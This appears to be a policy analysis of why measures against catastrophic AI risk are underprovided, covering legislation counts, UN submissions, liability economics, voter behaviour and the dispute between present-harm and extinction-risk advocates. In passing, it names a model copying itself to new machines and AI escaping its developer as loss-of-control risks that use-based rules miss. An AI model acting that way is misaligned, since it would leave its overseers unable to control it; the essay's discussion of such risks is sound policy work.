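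A larger problem is that the count treats every law equally. A deepfake statute covers people in one state who make a particular kind of image, while California's SB 53 covers the companies that train the most capable models, wherever their customers live. If each of the two frontier laws of 2025 had fifty times the weight of any other law, they would make up 41% of the year's weighted total, compared with 1.4% of the unweighted count. Fifty is an arbitrary figure, and someone who thinks SB 53 does little beyond requiring paperwork would choose a much smaller one. But measuring how much protection the laws give requires some such weight, and people who care about different risks disagree about what it should be.

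### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company at the frontier and must govern models that someone else builds. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined twenty such places, including the European Union, as of 30 July 2026. They went through primary legal texts one provision at a time and recorded confirmed absences as well as provisions. They looked for four things that together would form a chain from foreseeing harm to reporting it:

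- duties to assess systemic risk
- evaluation and verification of models
- prohibitions, with some way to detect breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. But only five have more than one provision in each area, and only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Several of these countries have government bodies that evaluate models, but almost none of those bodies has the power to act on its findings.

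The prohibitions restrict what a person or company does with a system nearly four times as often as they restrict what a system can do. Restrictions on use, such as a ban on using AI to commit fraud, let authorities prosecute offenders, but they leave a gap for loss of control because they don't address a model's ability to copy itself to new machines, at least until the model has done so. Four in five of the public bodies with a role in these rules received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a subject of regulation, so they tend to regulate the parties they already knew, such as platforms, banks and purchasers.

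These results fit the World Internet Conference's finding that few countries have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, although the two samples and methods differ. They are also weaker evidence about catastrophe than the phrase "systemic risk" suggests, because general-purpose models can cause many kinds of harm. Schwab and colleagues, for example, cite the generation of sexual images of children as a harm that depends on developers' choices during training. A provision in one of the four areas may have nothing to do with mass death, so the share of binding provisions aimed at catastrophe must be below 22%, and could be far below it.

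### Who raises the subject

Public statements may change sooner than laws and official documents, which take years to appear. In 2026 the United Nations invited written submissions for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and IT-Online, a South African news site, reported more than 1,500 of them. For a mid-2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, collected 1,534 submissions and searched them for exact words. "Cyber" appeared in 518 (34%), biological risk in 32 (2%), "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" in 15 each (1%), and "takeover" in one.

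A reader of the post objected that many submissions discuss these dangers in different terms, and had a language model read all 1,534. It found 108 (7%) that raised loss of control or a similar concern, from bodies as varied as the African Union, South Korea's AI safety institute and the G20 Interfaith Forum. The post's author replied that loss of control is a broader idea than human extinction or disempowerment. CeSIA's own tool had tagged 64 submissions (4%) as concerned with AI pursuing its own goals, and only about nine of those (0.6% of all submissions) framed the danger in existential terms.

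The number of submissions is therefore one, nine, 64 or 108, depending on the question and the reader. The keyword search for "takeover" is clearly too narrow. *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the human-rights institute IHRB, names loss of control as a possible cause of large-scale harm in a passage the search would miss. The figure of 64 is the best one to compare with the federal documents, because CeSIA's tag matches the name of the MIT category. The shares are then 4% for the UN submissions and 5.6% for the federal documents. Both are low, but the difference between them means little because the two scorers may not apply the category in the same way.

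A submission can also mention catastrophic risk without supporting work on it. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, asks for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". A search for "existential" would count that as attention to existential risk. CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and a network that works on free expression and privacy, urge the UN to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. The language-model recount tried to separate out cases like these, and put those that were sceptical or neutral about loss of control at under 1%. Open opposition seems rare, at least in this consultation, and most submissions left the subject out.

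According to the same post, 40 of the 535 members of the US Congress, or about 7%, have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) or loss of control. They are split fairly evenly between the parties, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in a slightly earlier count. The author thinks only about three of them would push for safety even if it hurt them politically. The others range from having heard of the problem to being convinced by it.

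The post also says that the number has doubled roughly every 5.5 months since early 2023, when it was a handful. That rate cannot be right for the whole period, because five members in early 2023 would have become more than 700 by mid-2026, which exceeds the size of Congress. Going from five to 40 in about 40 months is three doublings, or one every 13 months. The faster rate may describe a shorter period. At the slower rate, it would take more than two further years for a third of Congress to have spoken about the subject, and speaking about it is much easier than voting for a law.

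### Staff and access

Counts of people working on each topic are scarcer than counts of documents. The CeSIA post estimates that roughly 45 organisations and 500 people worldwide work on the governance side of AI safety, excluding the technical organisations that 80,000 Hours includes in its headcounts. It compares this with the 3,907 non-governmental organisations that the UN climate convention had admitted as observers by 2025, about 87 times as many organisations. The author acknowledges that this comparison makes the climate field look larger than it is, because the observers include industry groups.

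Most people in AI safety governance study policy rather than lobby for it. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Both the Center and the author who repeats its estimate want funders to pay for more advocacy, so they had a reason to define the two categories in a way that made the gap look large. A think-tank researcher who briefs congressional staff every month could be counted as either. But advocates would reach half the total, about 130, only if the imbalance were mostly an artefact of the definitions.

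How often officials meet each side may matter more than how many people each side employs. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the CeSIA post cites. Of these, 84 were with industry (including ten with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics. The figures don't show how many of the 84 touched on catastrophic risk, but some probably did, because the largest developers had policies on it. The 12 civil-society meetings had to cover all of campaigners' concerns about AI, from privacy and policing to extinction.

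## Why measures against rare disasters are underprovided

Industry had much greater access to the European Commission because companies knew roughly what the AI Act might cost them, while most of the people a catastrophe would hurt had no particular reason to contact it. Economists and political scientists described several such imbalances long before AI became a common concern. Each leads to underprovision, meaning that people supply less of a protective measure than they would if they weighed its cost against its benefit to everyone affected.

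If these explanations hold for AI, hiring more people into AI policy may do little about catastrophic risk, because whoever pays them will probably assign them to problems whose solution benefits the payer.

### Protection that everybody shares

Preventing a global disaster is a public good, because it protects people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and averts $10 billion of expected harm worldwide. A government may count only the harm to its own people. If they would suffer 4% of the total, about the American share of world population, the government counts $0.4 billion of benefit against a $1 billion cost and declines to fund the measure.

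The result depends heavily on each country's share of the harm. Any country that expected to suffer more than 10% of it would pay for the whole measure itself. If the harm fell in proportion to economic output, the United States would bear about a quarter of it, or $2.5 billion, and would buy the measure. Three countries that each expected 4% of the harm could also split the cost, each paying $0.33 billion for $0.4 billion of protection. None could drop out and still be protected, because the other two would no longer find the measure worth the money. But a fourth country would have no reason to join them.

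In *Coping with catastrophic risks*, an essay for Project Syndicate, the American judge Richard Posner writes that smaller and poorer countries delay action in the hope that richer ones will pay, and that the richer ones hesitate because paying would reward the delay.

AI adds a further problem because only a few countries host frontier developers. Those countries would bear most of the losses from restricting them, while every country would share the protection. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. The United States alone would bear that loss of position. Misuse is a partial exception, since an attack on a power grid mostly hurts one country, which therefore has good reason to pay for its own defence.

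### Losses larger than the company

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only until its money runs out. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a simple model in which a company chooses how much to spend on care, x. An accident that would do harm L has probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society does best if the company minimises x + p(x)L. But if the company's assets, A, are smaller than L and it cares only about its own expected costs, it will minimise x + p(x)A. It therefore takes too little care, and if A is small enough it takes none.

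Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, of which the firm bears $0.5 billion, or 5%. A $1 billion safety measure that halves the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the firm's expected loss by only $0.25 billion, so a firm that considered only its liability would not buy it.

The same distortion affects the decision whether to build at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, just because it could never pay for them.

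Those figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care, and Shavell shows that this rule gives a stronger incentive. Suppose the safety measure cost $0.4 billion and courts treated it as due care. Under strict liability the firm would still refuse, because the measure would cut its expected liability by only $0.25 billion. Under negligence it would adopt the measure, because doing so would remove the entire $0.5 billion of expected liability. At the original price of $1 billion it would refuse under either rule. A negligence rule also requires courts to define due care, and there is little agreement on what that means for frontier models.

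Insurance does not solve the problem by itself. If a firm bears 5% of the expected harm, 95% of a full premium would cover losses it would otherwise never pay, so it has little reason to buy. Legislatures can make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. In Shavell's model, this produces the right amount of care if insurers can observe what the firm does and set the premium accordingly. If they cannot, the firm stops taking care altogether, because the insurer pays for all the harm and the premium stays the same. An insurer could check whether an AI developer ran a particular test, but could much less easily check whether the developer acted on a worrying result. Legislatures could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out some smaller firms that ought to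 take part.

A firm worth $50 billion is small for this industry. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars and could cover a $1 trillion loss on paper. But much of that value is expected profit, which the accident might destroy, so victims would probably collect far less. Liability gives no incentive to prevent human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Executives and staff would also die, and their wish to stay alive is a real incentive that the model leaves out, but it reflects the value of only a few thousand lives out of billions.

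Shavell's paper also considers direct safety regulation, which makes a company take precautions whatever its assets. The regulator's ability to work out what to require limits the value of such regulation. Regulation also leaves the company with too strong an incentive to engage in the activity, because obeying the rules costs less than the expected harm.

### Organised opponents and scattered beneficiaries

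A legislature has to pass those regulations, and the people who would benefit from them are in a poor position to press for them. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to pursue an interest their members all share. Each member gets the benefit whether or not they contribute, and no single contribution makes much difference. Small groups with a lot at stake per member organise more easily.

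Suppose a rule on frontier models costs five developers $200 million each and is worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The total benefit is $3.4 billion and the total cost is $1 billion. Each developer would rationally spend up to $200 million to defeat the rule, but a citizen who gave up an afternoon to support it would lose time worth more than $10.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for rules whose costs fall on a few and whose benefits are spread thinly. Legislatures sometimes pass such rules, but this usually takes someone to campaign for people who have not organised, and often a scandal or crisis to attract attention. When both the costs and the benefits fall on identifiable groups, Wilson expected organised interests to compete, and either side can win.

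### What voters reward

Voters could correct these imbalances by rewarding politicians who prevent disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters do this. The study matched presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in the three years before each election. It separated relief, mostly payments after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. It compared each county with itself over time, allowing for nationwide swings.

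Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.77 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Its estimated effect was −0.14, compared with 0.45 for relief on the same scale. Allowing for statistical error, the true figure could be as high as about 0.07, still far below the figure for relief.

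Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The margin of error on the total runs from about $3 to $27, and even the lowest figure exceeds the dollar spent. These are averages, so the next project might return less than earlier ones did. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

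Impatience doesn't seem to explain this. Voters responded about as strongly to relief over the whole three years as to relief in the last year alone. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments for lost crops, but not collective relief like clearing debris. Preventing an AI catastrophe has the same political drawback as clearing debris, since neither pays individuals directly. The data can't settle whether voters would reward preparedness that did go to individuals, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending did.

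The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research published in 2022, concludes that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators typically think. Healy and Malhotra also looked at Project Impact, a federal programme that in the late 1990s gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters and publicly involved local businesses and leaders. From 1996 to 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because the communities may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that prevention can win votes if people see it happening.

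### Disasters nobody has seen

Successful prevention is hard to see. When a levee holds, voters don't see the flood it prevented. A rule that stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model would have the same problem, and the developer could also plausibly say the model had been safe.

Posner's essay, written a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, applies this to officials. If such a wave kills 250,000 people once a century, it kills an average of 2,500 a year, which easily justifies a cheap warning system. But the chance of a once-a-century disaster within a four-year term is only about 4%, so an official who skips the warning system will most likely leave office with their career undamaged. Officials also have too much to attend to, so they ignore risks below some threshold. When Posner wrote, NASA was spending $4 million of its more than $10 billion budget on mapping dangerous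 asteroids.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) gives three reasons why rare catastrophes are neglected. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and for these events there is none. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so a billion deaths do not seem a thousand times worse than a million. And the threat of legal punishment deters too little when the harm exceeds what anyone could pay. A society can learn from repeated disasters such as overfishing, but it may not survive a one-time catastrophe to learn from it. Wiener thinks this inability to learn is a better argument for acting in advance than any other, including uncertainty about the odds.

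*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews from 2019 and 2020 with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. Several said that better arrangements would come only after a disaster of some size. One person who had written AI policy was not sure what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. Nathan and Hyams found interviewees through their own contacts and then through the interviewees' contacts, so the sample can't show how common these views are.

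### How well this fits AI

If these explanations are right, a growing AI policy field will add people mainly where victims are identifiable and organised. State legislation in 2026 fits this prediction. Companion chatbots drew far more new laws than frontier models did, and parents of children harmed by chatbots can testify at hearings. Discrimination fits less well, because broad protections against it lost ground in the same months even though its victims are identifiable and have experienced advocates. Employers and software companies had organised too, which makes the dispute over those protections one of Wilson's contests between interests.

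The federal documents fit this explanation least well. They mention weapons and cyberattacks about as often as discrimination, although no AI system has yet caused mass deaths. The influence of security agencies explains this better than the presence of victims, because the agencies already have budgets and a mandate to worry about attacks. So an organised constituency, which can be a government department, probably matters more than identifiable victims. Loss of control has no such constituency and no identifiable victims, which may help explain why officials write so little about it.

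This affects how much the wider field can help. If most new jobs are in consumer protection, little of the work will help prevent catastrophes, and nearly all of what new security officials contribute will concern misuse. Philanthropic funders are the natural exception because they don't need votes or profits.

The obvious objection is that the public is already worried about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said development was too fast and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic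 about AI's Impact* found that 65%, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

These numbers are strong evidence that a politician could support strict rules without offending most voters, but weaker evidence that voters will punish one who doesn't. A survey prompts people to consider the subject and lets them call every goal important without choosing between them. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers scored about as high as human control. "Human control" may also mean different things to different people, from having a doctor check a diagnosis to preventing an AI system from escaping its developer. Pew's measure of concern rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within two points of 52% since, although AI has advanced enormously.

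Elections depend on the worries voters have in mind without being prompted. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that AI was not "very front of mind" for the general public, and that around a fifth of people say they are not sure when asked some questions. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became prominent in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. Olson and Wilson would expect this sort of issue to matter, because data centres affect particular towns and may raise people's monthly bills.

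Even if voters had a strong preference, they would also have trouble expressing it. Few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, and respondents to a Fox News poll split almost evenly on whether the industry (28%), the states (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee it. Since neither party has an advantage on the issue, one that took a clear position on catastrophic risk might gain votes, but none of these polls measures how many.

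The theory is consistent with some developers asking for rules, and even with the leaders of frontier companies calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A company that takes expensive precautions alone loses ground to rivals that don't, and a rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. A company that can't afford to supply the protection by itself therefore has reason to ask for such a rule. It may still oppose a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors.

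A harder objection is that some experts do not think the probability of catastrophe is low. In *The Japanese Catastrophe* (2011), Posner defines a catastrophic risk as one whose probability is very low, or unknown but believed to be low, and says that people will make strenuous efforts to avert a likely loss. The earlier example of a $1 billion measure that halves the chance of $1 trillion of harm partly supports this, since raising the initial chance from 1% to 10% raises the measure's expected benefit from $5 billion to $50 billion.

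| Who decides | Share of the benefit counted | Value if the chance is 1% | Value if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | 100% | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Firm worth $50 billion | 5% | $0.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Country with 4% of the harm | 4% | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |

At 10%, the firm and the country would both buy the measure. They would still refuse one that cost $10 billion, such as a long delay to a major model, even though its benefit to the world would be five times its cost. Firms and governments that believe catastrophe is fairly likely should therefore take cheap precautions but not expensive ones. This seems to fit current practice, in which companies publish safety frameworks and run tests but rarely stop work for long. High estimates among specialists also change little until officials share them, and Wiener expects experts to worry more than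 the public about dangers nobody has experienced.

Rare events do sometimes produce strong protection, and commercial aviation is the usual example. Air crashes are rare per flight but common enough worldwide for investigators to learn from each one. The victims are identifiable, and frightened passengers can stop buying tickets, so careless airlines lose money. Healy and Malhotra discuss airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the government invested heavily in preventing another attack on passenger jets. They think the difference from flood defences is that everyone who flies sees the security checks.

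In both cases the protection followed a disaster that the country survived, but a disaster's effect on public opinion can be brief. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Californians voted by 64% to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters there ranked flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the drop, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it. A serious but limited AI accident might open a similar period of a year or two in which legislators would pass rules they had previously ignored. They could pass them that quickly only if someone had already drafted them.

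## Whether concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe compete

If the public attends to AI only briefly, people working on its different dangers may be competing for that attention. The dispute over this became bitter in 2023. That May, leading scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

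Researchers who study AI's existing harms objected within weeks. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called extinction a "ghost story" that was diverting attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing, thought a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from harms they could start reducing immediately. In October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the editors of *Nature*, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee also warned policymakers against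 distraction but added that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

Critics still complain that warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms, and they often question the motives behind those warnings. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that independent experts are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That is a good answer about motives, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings are a distraction, because even sincere warnings can crowd out other subjects.

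The opposite claim, that work on present harms displaces work on catastrophe, matters more for the neglect of catastrophic risk. Legislators who have passed a law on chatbots or hiring software may feel that they have dealt with AI. Funders and researchers may prefer problems they can fix one at a time, while developers keep building more capable systems as long as each one avoids the flaws people have complained about. Some people who fear extinction also blame disputes over bias for making "safety" a suspect word in the Trump administration.

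Both claims assume that attention to AI is roughly fixed, but interest in one danger of a technology could draw people toward its other dangers, or take attention from subjects unrelated to AI.

### Experiments with headlines

The best evidence is on whether concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms, as Whittaker and Buolamwini worried. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

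Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk. The adjusted P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected because the study tested many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
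|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (P below 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could do immediate harm. Only the result in the last row suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, about 5% of the scale. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment, so it was probably noise. But each person in the second experiment rated only one statement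 about immediate harms, while everyone in the third rated every statement, and considering all the dangers together may have made it harder to forget any of them.

Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. That seems right for individuals' opinions just after reading a few headlines. A year of news coverage might have a different effect, and survey answers may not carry over to funding decisions or votes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether extinction narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

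The experiments also provide little evidence on whether talk of present harms lowers concern about catastrophe. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risk. Their article plots those ratings without reporting a test of whether concern about extinction fell, but the data are public, so anyone could run one. There seems to be no published replication, and no experiment designed to answer this question. The nearest evidence is a correlation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that people who see AI mainly as a risk tend to have closely connected worries about it. That is more consistent with one worry increasing another than with competition, but it could simply reflect a general tendency to worry.

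### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Funding and media coverage may shift even if opinion doesn't. In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who acknowledged being closer to the people worried about extinction looked for signs of this in several kinds of public data.

One part used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other subjects, including algorithmic bias, copyright and particular critics and organisations. The estimate was indistinguishable from zero for ten of the 14. Interest in existential risk appeared to raise interest in the linguist Emily Bender and in Buolamwini's organisation, and to lower interest in copyright and "AI ethics". Interest in copyright fell most, by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in existential risk.

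These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The model allowed for general interest in AI, which raises searches on every subject, but assumed that all other influences on the subjects were independent. A single Senate hearing that covered both extinction and copyright would violate that assumption. The model also assumed that interest in extinction affects interest in the other subjects and never the reverse, so it could not have detected interest in present harms reducing interest in extinction.

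The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the fairness researcher Timnit Gebru, rose by about two-thirds. Leading critics also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. This is good evidence that the attention paid to extinction risk in spring 2023 did not cause an immediate collapse in support for these groups and critics. But foundations take months to decide on grants, and interest in AI was rising after ChatGPT's release, so the critics might have gained even more without the competition.

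Policy in 2023 gives mixed evidence on whether the two concerns compete. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risk. At the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk were about catastrophic dangers. The organisers justified this by saying that other international processes already covered other risks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once argued that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms, has since said that the argument was wrong about both individuals and the coalitions that lobby for policy. He cites the executive order as a case where the two coalitions helped each other.

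*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts politicians from current harms. Even if politicians were focusing on future systems, talk of extinction need not be the cause, and the focus need not reduce action on current harms. The reverse claim, that concern about current harms reduces action on catastrophic risk, should meet the same standard, and the evidence for it is at least as thin.

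### Worry and attention in climate policy

Climate researchers have studied a similar question for longer. Their "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that concern about one problem falls as concern about others rises. Earlier studies suggested that the 2008 recession had reduced concern about climate change in this way.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of whether an immediate threat displaces concern about a longer-term one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people considered climate change, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change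 and 33% chose COVID-19.

Attention to climate change did fall. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped 56%, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following six months. So people can talk less about a problem and still worry about it. This is one more reason not to expect concern about AI in surveys to translate into votes.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a permanent worry for many people. The protests and wildfires between the two surveys may also have sustained concern that the pandemic would otherwise have reduced. Loss of control over AI is a much newer idea, so concern about it may be more like concern about the climate in 2008. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

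### When a mild measure weakens support for a strong one

A closer parallel to AI legislation comes from six experiments that three behavioural scientists published in 2019. The researchers asked people about two climate policies: a carbon tax of $40 per ton, and a "nudge", a mild measure that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

In the first experiment, 70% of people supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer, but only 55% did when they could also choose the nudge, even though they were free to choose both. The gap in later experiments on the carbon tax ranged from 8 to 19 points, and some of the smaller gaps were not statistically significant. The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs influencing policy. Their support for the tax was 76% when they considered it first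 and 59% when they considered the nudge first.

Offering the green nudge cut support for the carbon tax from 45% to 26%. The effect depended on the two policies addressing the same problem, since offering a nudge to save for retirement left support for the tax at 44%. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the green nudge.

Whether a law on present harms could similarly reduce support for a law on catastrophe therefore depends on whether people see the two as the same problem. Hoes and Gilardi found that their participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate groups, which suggests that for most people a rule on hiring software is more like the retirement nudge. A weak law on frontier models is more like the green nudge, because a voter or legislator who hears that developers must now publish safety frameworks may see less need for a regulator with the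 power to halt a model.

The analogy is imperfect because people expect to pay a carbon tax themselves, which gives them a reason to settle for something painless, whereas the direct cost of rules on frontier models falls on a few companies. It is uncertain how much this difference matters. Stressing the tax's cost lowered support for it without widening the gap, while telling people that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes closed the gap.

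The gap also closed when the researchers told people how little the nudge would do. Support for the tax was 72% among these people, compared with 60% among those who considered the nudge first without that information, and support for the nudge stayed about the same. Advocates of a modest AI law could try this by saying plainly which dangers it leaves untouched. The modest laws so far do not seem to have satisfied the American public, since a majority in the Annenberg survey wanted government to do more.

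### Two communities

Even if voters can hold both concerns at once, the organisations that act on them may still hinder each other. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a dispute that extends to terminology. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a wrongful arrest caused by a biased system is not a safety matter, and calling present harms "short-term" makes the people who work on them sound short-sighted. Each side has also questioned the other's integrity. Some fairness researchers trace fears of extinction to eugenics, while some people worried about extinction have dismissed bias as a "pet issue". Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel stems partly from disagreement about how likely AI systems are to escape control, which more courteous debate would not resolve.

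The two sides also have different funders and political allies. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have been major funders of fairness groups. Wealthy technology donors, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, have supported work on extinction risk, and both were early investors in the AI company Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who campaigns on catastrophic risk, warns that parts of the movement may be "too cozy with AI companies" (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes the same charge against effective altruism, the philanthropic movement many of these donors and researchers come from. As Arnold and Toner point out, the left shares fairness advocates' concerns about racial,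 labour and environmental harms, which gives advocates on catastrophic risk a reason to keep their distance from fairness groups when Republicans hold power.

Arnold and Toner think the industry benefits most when the two sides attack each other, because they "help clear the field for tech lobbyists". Unlike displacement, where one side gains what the other loses, this may leave both sides with weaker laws.

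The split narrowed in 2026. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against extinction risk. The Pro-Human AI Coalition brings together more than 50 organisations, and one of its co-founders also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with extinction. Signing a declaration takes little effort, however, and doesn't require signatories to share money or staff. Another signatory is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability. Its president, Merve Hickok, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to the opposing camps had polarised the field just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

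### Whether to name the worst risks in public

Advocates worried about catastrophe now disagree about how much to talk about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for leading with harms people face in daily life. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They think it arose because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

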